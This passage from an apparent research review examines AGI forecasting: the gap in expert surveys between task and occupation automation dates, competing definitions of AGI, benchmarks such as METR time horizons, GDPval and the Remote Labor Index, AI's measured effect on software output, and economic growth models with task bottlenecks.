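Katja Grace, who led the surveys, meant "task" to be general enough that an occupation could itself be one complicated task, according to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*. On that reading, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation better and more cheaply too, so the date for occupations can't be later than the date for tasks. Yet respondents gave dates for occupations that were between 56 and 104 years later.

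Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, so no one gave contradictory answers. But random assignment should have produced two groups with similar opinions, and AI Impacts has found a large gap between their answers in every round.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. They also describe AI Impacts' results using Müller and Bostrom's easier definition, which requires AI to do most professions as well as a typical person. Together the two mistakes make the gap look reasonable, as though one group had predicted when AI could do most jobs and the other had predicted when it would actually replace every worker. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of their text, which the researchers then checked.

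The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks what the researchers could have been imagining. Together, the two dates imply that machines would be better than people at everything, including AI research, yet still unable to do some human jobs several generations later. He concludes that the respondents did not think hard about it and assumed that life would go on more or less as normal. This may be true of some, but carelessness alone doesn't explain why one question consistently gets the later date.

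*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says the cause is unknown but identifies two relevant differences between the sets of questions. One is that only respondents asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations could allow for a war or a ban on research, which would make their dates later.

A rough calculation suggests that fear of disruption can't be the main cause of the gap. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 10 per cent chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, so their estimate for 2037 was probably about 30 per cent. They gave only a 10 per cent chance that machines could do every occupation by 2037. Fear of disruption would explain that difference only if respondents expected a two-in-three chance of a disaster severe enough to prevent automation by 2037, and few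 of them can have believed that.

The other difference is that AI Impacts asked the second group about several particular occupations before asking about all of them. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's day will remember the emergencies, the frightened patients and the responsibility for mistakes, whereas someone who reads "every task" may think only of separate pieces of work, such as writing a report or recognising a tumour. This explanation seems more promising, because respondents would then read "task" more narrowly than Grace intended, but nobody can be sure until a survey varies the introduction and the wording separately.

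AI Impacts calculates the dates in a way that magnifies any difference in opinion. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent supplies only three pairs of a year and a probability. Some respondents estimate the probability that the event will happen by given years, and others name the years by which the probability will reach given levels. AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs and combines the curves. If a respondent gives the event less than a 50 per cent chance of happening by the last given year, the fitted curve alone determines the year in which the probability reaches 50 per cent.

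In the 2023 survey, the combined curve for occupations rises from 10 per cent in 2037 to 50 per cent in 2116, an average of half a percentage point a year. If every respondent had given probabilities 5 points higher, the 50 per cent date would have been about ten years earlier. The curve for tasks rises by about 2 points a year, so the same change would have moved its 50 per cent date by only two or three years. Because the slopes differ, the two curves are only 10 years apart at the 10 per cent level but 69 years apart at the 50 per cent level. The survey is more reliable for preparing for an early arrival than for choosing a single most likely year.

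When Adamczewski pools the answers about tasks and occupations, he gets a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This range represents the researchers' opinions better than 2047 or 2116 alone, because each of those dates leaves out the researchers who were asked the other question.

### Is paid work a measure of intelligence?

Even if it is clearly worded, a forecast about work may not be a forecast about intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that economic value is not a property of a mind. A machine can displace workers because it is cheap or works on a huge scale. Shipping containers, for example, replaced many dock workers but have no intelligence. A machine could also match people at something that has no labour market, such as comforting a friend, and an economic definition would not count that ability.

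The paper also scores definitions on how well they could settle a public dispute about whether AGI has arrived. It uses five criteria:

1. The definition supplies a test on whose result competent people would agree.
2. It requires breadth across different fields.
3. It states whether the AI must act autonomously.
4. It specifies the standard of comparison, such as an average adult or an expert.
5. Its meaning stays the same over time.

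OpenAI's charter gets a middle score on all five criteria. "Most economically valuable work" covers many fields, but whoever applies the definition can choose which occupations to include. The charter says AGI must be "highly autonomous" but gives no checkable condition for this. It compares AI with human workers but doesn't specify how good the workers are or how much supervision the AI may have. It also doesn't explain how to interpret the definition as occupations change. Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system learns, scores higher on three criteria. A vague claim that AI outperforms people at most cognitive tasks scores lower on four.

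This vagueness can also benefit the company that wrote the definition. OpenAI can suggest that AGI is near when it wants to raise money and distant when it wants to avoid regulation. The paper doesn't claim that OpenAI does this deliberately, but it recommends checking who wrote a definition, who decides whether an AI meets it and who can change it.

One person chose the definitions and assigned all the scores, and nobody has tested whether other judges would agree. The scores also reflect how useful a definition is for settling public disputes. According to the paper, forecasters might weigh the criteria differently because they need definitions tied to measurable trends.

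The argument for economic definitions is that society cares about AI largely because of its effect on work. A government planning unemployment benefits needs to know when machines will be able to replace lorry drivers and accountants, whether or not the machines think as people do. The objection that economic value isn't a property of a mind matters little for that purpose. It matters more when someone uses a labour forecast to predict when AI will be able to design a better successor, since designing one might require only a few kinds of work.

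Economic definitions also make it hard to forecast from official statistics. Government figures on employment, wages and output record what employers have done, but most of the definitions in the table require only that machines could do the work. A forecaster can't find the year in which every job becomes automatable just by extending the trend in employment, and has to rely on experts' opinions or tests of AI systems instead.

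### Choosing what to forecast

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding which of three stages a forecast is about. In the first, a capability exists in one system, perhaps only inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when people build the capability into widely used products. The third is transformation, which begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, employment or national security. AI researchers usually forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

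The stages can be far apart. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took another two to four decades to rise. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A sufficiently capable AI might also help people deploy it. But using a chatbot is easier than reorganising a hospital around one, so the number of users is a poor predictor of when the last stage will begin.

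People who agree on a stage and a definition can still disagree about the forecast. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about dates. Some expect larger versions of current systems to be enough, while others think AGI will need new methods.

What to forecast depends on the decision the forecast will inform. Ministers planning schools or retraining can watch for effects on the economy, which give them more time to observe and adjust. Officials responsible for preventing cyberattacks need to forecast the particular ability that makes an attack possible, because it might do harm before anyone deploys it widely and before AI satisfies any of the definitions of AGI. In 2024 exercises that simulated the arrival of AGI, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they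 defined AGI and how much time they thought they had to respond.

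## Do measures of AI capability track economic output?

Test scores help an economic forecast only if higher scores tend to bring more output later. Some measures are closer to paid work than others. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, METR's time horizon rates tasks by how long people take to do them, OpenAI's GDPval uses work products from dozens of occupations, and the Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects.

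### Benchmarks and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. Most are useful for only a few years at best, because models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index so that researchers can compare models over longer periods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

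σ(α(C − D)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The steeper the slope, the faster scores change around that point.

Suppose model P scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark and model Q scores 50 per cent on a hard one, but they have no test in common. Model R scores 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 12 per cent on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, R's capability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's. P's capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty and Q's equals the hard one's, so Q is 4 units more capable than P.

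Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Like a utility function, the resulting scale has an arbitrary unit and starting point. Epoch AI fixes both by giving 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025), according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). It gives OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra 167 points (*GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). Astra's 17-point gain over GPT-5 is therefore slightly smaller than GPT-5's 20-point gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But we can't tell from a score of 167 what Astra's work is worth to an employer.

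The single number also leaves out differences between models. Several Claude models did worse than their overall capability predicted on a benchmark that uses images, and some did better than predicted on one for software. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model, but chose to use one for simplicity. Epoch AI's benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and multi-step computer tasks, so a model gets no credit for anything else.

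METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this decline and finds the task length at which a model would succeed half the time, which is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. Task length is the time a person needs, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

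In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 a time horizon of 214 minutes. A correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

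Capability scores and time horizons largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon with an R² of 0.85, meaning that it accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation between models. But both measures rely on tasks with clear instructions and easily scored results, so their agreement isn't evidence about the economy. The 50 per cent success rate used to define the time horizon is also too low for most jobs.

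### Professional tasks and freelance projects

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tried to measure work that employers pay for. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. From each sector they chose the mostly computer-based occupations with the largest total wages. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quotation for a buyer of medical equipment. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

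For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, both unlabelled. Some could probably guess which was which, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. In the first results, the experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent by February 2026. Two experts who grade the same pair agree only 71 per cent of the time, so these percentages depend on fine judgements.

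*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly through the website Upwork, including animations, architectural plans and product designs. Each project comes with the client's brief and the freelancer's finished work. The average project had taken 28.9 hours and cost $633. Three evaluators compare an AI system's version with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

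In October 2025 the best system, the commercial AI agent Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2 per cent, so it had succeeded mainly on cheaper ones. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached an automation rate of 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

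| Measure | What models are tested on | Who or what decides the score | Score in 2025 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Dozens of benchmarks | Each benchmark's own marking, combined by a formula | GPT-5: 150 | GPT-6 Astra: 167 (September) |
| METR's time horizon | Tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have been timed on | Success or failure on each task | GPT-5: 214 minutes | Claude Mythos Preview: at least 16 hours (May) |
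| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, of which experts grade 220 | Experts who compare the work with a professional's | Claude Opus 4.1: 47.6% | GPT-5.2 Pro: 74% (February) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Three evaluators who judge as a client would | Manus: 2.5% | Claude Fable 5: 15.8% (mid-2026) |

### Why did GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ so much?

The GDPval and Remote Labor Index teams both published results in October 2025 after testing GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The GDPval results suggested that the best models were close to matching professionals. On the Remote Labor Index, the three models completed between 0.8 and 2.1 per cent of projects.

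The main reason is probably that the kinds of work differ. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, usually delivered as documents or spreadsheets. Mazeika and colleagues needed projects that evaluators could view or listen to in a web browser, so they included a lot of video, sound and three-dimensional design, at which models were much weaker. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of the AI systems' work, missing parts in 35.7 per cent and corrupted files in 17.6 per cent. One system delivered an eight-second video to a client who wanted eight minutes. The few successes included written reports and interactive charts, which are closer to GDPval's tasks, as well as some sound editing and logo design.

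The length of the projects seems to matter less, although they take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took the freelancer and found that models succeeded at least as often on the longer ones. Models couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding jobs in minutes. The centre concluded that METR's method, which assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI, doesn't work for this mix of projects. A 16-hour time horizon in software therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 16 hours of an architect's work.

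Poor tools also held the models back at first, but they can't explain most of the difference. Brand and Burnham report that the models originally had one hour per project and little of the software that designers use. When the evaluators gave Claude Opus 4.5 more time and better software, it still completed only about 4 per cent of projects.

The graders may also have applied different standards. Brand and Burnham point out that nobody knows whether GDPval's experts judged the work as a paying customer would or were swayed by its appearance. A well-presented report with a small error may still beat a professional's report, but a floor plan that doesn't match the client's sketch is useless.

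Neither percentage measures the share of the economy that AI could automate. GDPval leaves out physical work, conversations with colleagues and anything that depends on unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index leaves out teamwork and contact with clients. It also leaves out the programming behind websites, which current models do comparatively well, so in that respect it probably understates their ability.

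An automation rate also doesn't show how much money a client would save. The Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 in AI fees, because more than five in six attempts failed. The average freelancer charged $633. Actual spending was lower because many attempts stayed below the limit, but a client would also have to check every attempt to find the good ones. Mazeika and colleagues' measure of savings uses the cheapest acceptable version of each project and leaves out the money spent on failures.

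Better models explain only part of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent. By 2026 the systems also had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised the work before delivery. These improvements should count when assessing what AI can do for a client, but measuring progress in the models themselves would require testing old and new models with the same tools.

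### From code to finished software

Software is a good place to trace how AI's abilities affect output, because developers' tools record much of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that have been made part of it, normally after a colleague has reviewed them.

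He et al. studied data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI. They also compared these developers with coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months, to account for anything that affected the whole company.

Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, but AI caused only part of this increase. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that using AI raised a developer's output by 46 per cent at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12 per cent when developers started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two other methods put the average effect at only 14 and 18 per cent, and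 the 18 per cent estimate could be due to chance. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. These checks suggest that developers did produce more code, but they don't measure what the extra code was worth.

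The company then had to review all this code. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The company handed much of the reviewing to AI, and automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable unlabelled ones.

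Code quality did not visibly collapse. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. However, these measures don't detect code that works now but will be hard to maintain later.

The gain also depended on the age of the project. Using AI raised output by about 44 per cent in projects created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. He and colleagues note that this fits an earlier field study in which experienced open-source developers were 19 per cent slower with AI. They regard their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

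More code is valuable only if someone uses it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that tracked software from coding to release and download. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. If total downloads had stayed the same, the average release would have had about 23 per cent fewer downloads.

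This gap probably overstates the loss between code and useful software. The 180 per cent figure is the highest estimate, new programs may need time to find users, and downloads don't measure what people would pay for a program. But He and colleagues' findings show the same pattern, in which AI speeds up the writing of code most and the gain shrinks as the code moves towards its users.

### Adoption, earnings and revenue

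According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), about 53 per cent of the population used generative AI within three years of its reaching the mass market, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet.

Firms have been slower to adopt AI. The share telling the US Census Bureau that they use it rose from 18 to 22 per cent over eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). The wording of the question didn't change, so it can't explain the rise. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a firm that has automated a department from one where a few employees draft emails with a chatbot.

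The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent.

That figure can understate progress. A company whose gain doubled still counts only once. Competition may also force companies to pass their savings on to customers, in which case output could grow while earnings stayed the same. On the other hand, managers may credit AI with earnings that their company would have had anyway.

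AI companies' own revenue has grown much faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). In *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), the news site Axios reported a further rise but cited unnamed sources, so that figure is less certain. Annualised revenue projects a short period's sales over a full year and can change quickly.

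Revenue is better evidence of value than a test score in one respect, because customers have to pay. But OpenAI's revenue is a cost to its customers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on the AI tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose to only about 1.7 times their earlier level. An AI company's sales can therefore multiply while its customers' output grows modestly, especially when customers are still experimenting.

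Revenue can also understate the benefit of AI. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was giving Americans a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it, so someone who gets useful advice from a free chatbot adds to the surplus but not to revenue.

### What explains the gap?

Slow adoption is the simplest explanation. Most US firms still don't use AI, and those that do may need time to learn. At He and colleagues' company, developers doubled their output only after about nine months with the tools. But slow adoption can't be the whole explanation, because the gain also shrinks among people who already use AI. By April 2026 about 90 per cent of the company's pull requests carried the AI label, and reviewing them was still a problem.

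The tests may also leave out the hard parts of a job. GDPval's instructions contain everything a model needs to know, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers and found that models were improving gradually across a broad range of tasks rather than jumping ahead on a few. But they chose more than 6,000 text-based tasks that language models could plausibly do, so progress on the rest of a job could still be slow.

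A fixed set of tasks also can't show how people's requests change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), a study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies have an interest in good news about AI and work, and clients may just have hired AI specialists for bigger jobs. Still, if clients commission more ambitious projects when work gets cheaper, the share of old projects that AI can complete will be a poor guide to how much work is left for freelancers.

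Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the main limit on AI's economic output is the cost of checking its work. In their model, computing power keeps making work cheaper to produce, but checking it takes scarce human time and experience. They point out that AI first became popular for conversation, pictures and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how much output is lost because of the cost of checking.

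The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to check AI work on freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with people about earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators accepted only 6.25 per cent, so a client who relied on it would have paid for a good deal of unusable work. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, along with a crude three-dimensional model that looked nothing like the picture. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the three-dimensional file in design software, which AI systems still use badly. The automated judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help researchers track progress, but it can't replace a client's inspection.

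Catalini and colleagues also warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI whose work it checks. Their company has taken that risk with much of its code and may not know the result for years.

The remaining explanation is that something later in the process limits output. A company may write and check twice as much software and still have the same number of salespeople and customers. A drug designer may find ten promising molecules and have the capacity to test only one. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's figures fit this explanation because more releases did not bring a matching rise in downloads.

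Each explanation predicts something different. If adoption is the problem, teams that have used AI heavily for a year or two should finish and sell much more than similar teams that started later. A company could test this by choosing at random which teams get AI first. If the capability tests leave out too much, scores should fall sharply when researchers withhold information, change the requirements halfway through or make the model question a client.

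A company could test whether checking is the limit by adding reviewers to some teams but not others, while keeping the AI the same. If the teams with more reviewers released more software of equal quality, checking had been holding them back. If they released more but customers bought no more, the limit would be at a later stage. A simpler method is to record how long work waits at each stage, since it usually piles up before the slowest one.

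The 2026 evidence doesn't rule out any of the four explanations, and they can all be true at once. Software offers the best evidence that the steps after coding limit output, because researchers can follow the work through several stages. There is much less evidence for other occupations, and slow adoption may explain more of the gap where few people use AI for serious work.

### What the evidence means for each definition

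People who define intelligence by abilities should mainly ask whether the benchmarks behind these scores cover the right abilities. People who define it by success in many environments should ask this too, but give more weight to results from unfamiliar and untidy settings. None of the four measures gives optimisation power in bits, because none includes a default distribution.

If intelligence is defined by efficiency, measuring it requires knowing how much a model cost to run as well as how it scored. Claude Fable 5 completed about twice as many freelance projects as Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.8, but its spending limit was three times as high. The Center for AI Safety raised the limit because the newer model's prices were higher. Without figures for actual spending, nobody can tell which model was more efficient.

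Nilsson's employment test and OpenAI's charter are about what AI could do, so GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are relevant to both. But a score of 74 per cent on GDPval doesn't mean AI can do 74 per cent of jobs. An accountant whose software handles three-quarters of the reports still has to find out what the client wants, check the results and answer for mistakes. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with near-perfect scores on these benchmarks would change how people work without replacing them.

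AI companies' revenue is relevant to the profit threshold in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but only after subtracting costs. The definition of transformative AI requires a large change in the world, and neither more pull requests nor higher AI sales amounts to that.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under eight months, but McKinsey found no increase over a year in the share of companies whose earnings AI had affected. A forecaster who saw only the index might have predicted a jump in earnings that didn't happen, or, having seen only McKinsey's figure, concluded that AI had stopped improving.

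## What do models of the whole economy predict?

If the work that AI can't do limits what a company sells, it may also limit the output of a whole economy. Growth economists use models to estimate this limit. Their forecasts range from 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year, or less, to output that becomes infinite before 2060. Most of the difference depends on how well more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another, and on whether machines will eventually do all the work.

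### How the remaining tasks limit output

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage in at least two centuries of automation. In their model, output requires many different tasks. People can do any of them, but machines can do only some. As technology improves, machines take over more tasks and people concentrate on the rest.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. At zero, tasks can't replace each other at all, just as extra wheels can't replace a car's missing engine. At one or above, unlimited amounts of some tasks would make total output unlimited. Aghion and colleagues assume a value below one, so scarce tasks limit total output.

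Suppose an economy has 100 workers split evenly across ten equally important tasks, and each worker produces one unit. Machines then make nine of the tasks free and unlimited. All 100 workers move to the tenth task, and its output rises from 10 units to 100. If tasks can't replace each other, the scarcest one determines total output, which therefore also rises tenfold.

At an elasticity of 0.5, total output is the harmonic mean of the ten quantities, which is 10 divided by the sum of 1/quantity for each task. At first each task adds 1/10 to the sum, so the sum is 1 and output is 10. After automation the nine free tasks add nothing and the tenth adds 1/100, so output is 1,000, a hundredfold rise. If the other 90 workers had stopped working instead of moving to the tenth task, output would have risen only tenfold.

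In general, if a share b of the tasks becomes free and the elasticity is ε, output can grow at most by a factor of

(1/(1 − b))^(1/(1 − ε)).

| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

The last tasks to be automated raise output the most. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first half of all tasks multiplies output by 4, while going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by 100. A forecaster who sees AI doing half of all tasks therefore can't conclude that half of its economic effect has already happened.

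These are upper limits, because no machine is free. In the model, automating one more task raises output only if each automated task already has more capital than each remaining task has labour. If machines are too scarce, output is higher when people keep some of the tasks that machines could do. Displaced workers also have to be able to do the remaining tasks, and a redundant accountant can't start work as an electrician the next day.

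### Why has automation not raised growth before?

An earlier model, published by the economist Joseph Zeira in 1998, used an elasticity of one. It implies that growth speeds up as machines take over more tasks. In the model, long-run growth would double if automation raised the share of income that goes to the owners of capital from one third to two thirds. But Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers arrived in that time without changing the trend.

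Aghion and colleagues explain this with Baumol's cost disease. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of GDP. Farm machinery made food cheap, but people did not eat proportionally more, so they spent a growing share of their income on other things. Automation increases the number of tasks that machines do but lowers the price of each. The two effects can cancel out, leaving machines with a stable share of the economy.

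In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth is steady, and capital's share of income settles at about a third, so people still earn about two thirds of all income although they do an ever smaller fraction of the tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year makes output grow by about 2 per cent a year in the long run. After some 70 years, half of the tasks are automated and output has quadrupled, which matches the table.

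Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer another explanation, in which people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, last revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek accept that this has happened but doubt that it can continue indefinitely. People have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and machines that had all of them could do the new tasks too.

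### What if software or office work became free?

It is hard to count the tasks in an economy, but easier to see how much people spend on them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, therefore use spending to estimate the effect of unlimited free software. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP and becomes free, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

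(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε)).

For software, this gives a gain of about 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 1 per cent at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

They then make the same calculation for cognitive labour, which covers everything a remote worker could do with a computer. Workers' pay makes up about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of it is for cognitive work. Making that third of the economy free and unlimited would raise GDP by less than 20 per cent, because people would still have to do the other jobs at their old pace.

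The figure is so low partly because the assumption that nothing else changes leaves the former office workers idle. If they made up half the workforce, moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48 per cent, using the same formula for output and no new capital. Retraining would take time, but the lower figure is a poor guide to the long run because it assumes that half the workforce never works again.

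Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes further limits that smarter software can't directly remove. AI will not create more land or natural resources, and organisations and governments change slowly. The blog's author, who edits the journal that published Jones's essay, expects gains of this size to take a few decades. A 20 per cent gain spread over 20 years would add less than 1 percentage point a year to growth.

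### Two futures from one model

Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which automation leads to more automation. Output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. To set the model's numbers, they needed a measure of past automation, so they asked OpenAI's research tool Deep Research to list essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. For American private business as a whole, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023.

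Machines had also improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth. Better machines therefore help mainly when they spread to new tasks, because the rest of the economy soon limits the gains from improving them at old ones.

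In their first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been without the acceleration. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model no longer describes a possible economy by that date.

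Long-run growth depends on whether there are a few tasks that machines can never do. Jones and Tonetti suggest that these might include comforting an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which the model sets at 0.5 per cent a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the model's first scenario, however, these two outcomes would look the same for about 75 years, because growth speeds up in the same way until the last tasks become important.

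A small measurement error could change the long-run result. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, and if that number is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. The first scenario has a value of 0.95, which implies growth of 19 per cent a year in the very distant future. By their rough formula, the value is just below 1 if machines take over 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and just above 1 if they take over 1.8 per cent. A language model's estimates aren't precise enough to distinguish those two rates. If the true rate of automation were half the estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

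The forecasts have changed between versions. An earlier draft put the gain in income by 2060 at 19 per cent instead of 13. The three growth rates marked on the chart for the fast scenario are 4.2, 6.1 and 9.6 per cent in the March 2026 version, but 4.7, 7.3 and 13.0 per cent in Jones's slides for a talk that May. Such changes are normal for unfinished work, and the contrast between the two scenarios remains.

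*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement about growth to bottlenecks, which economists regard as a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, a reply to Jones and Tonetti, credits Jones with taking the prospect of powerful AI seriously but expects much faster growth than his main scenarios do. Jones and Tonetti regard the two scenarios as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture. But the fast one only extends the computer industry's past record to everything else, and AI could exceed it because future machines could improve faster than computers have.

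### When output can buy more workers

When the four workers in the chair workshop had 16 machines instead of four, they made only twice as many chairs, because there were too few people to use the machines. Each doubling of both workers and machines would double the output, but an economy can't manufacture workers as it does machines.

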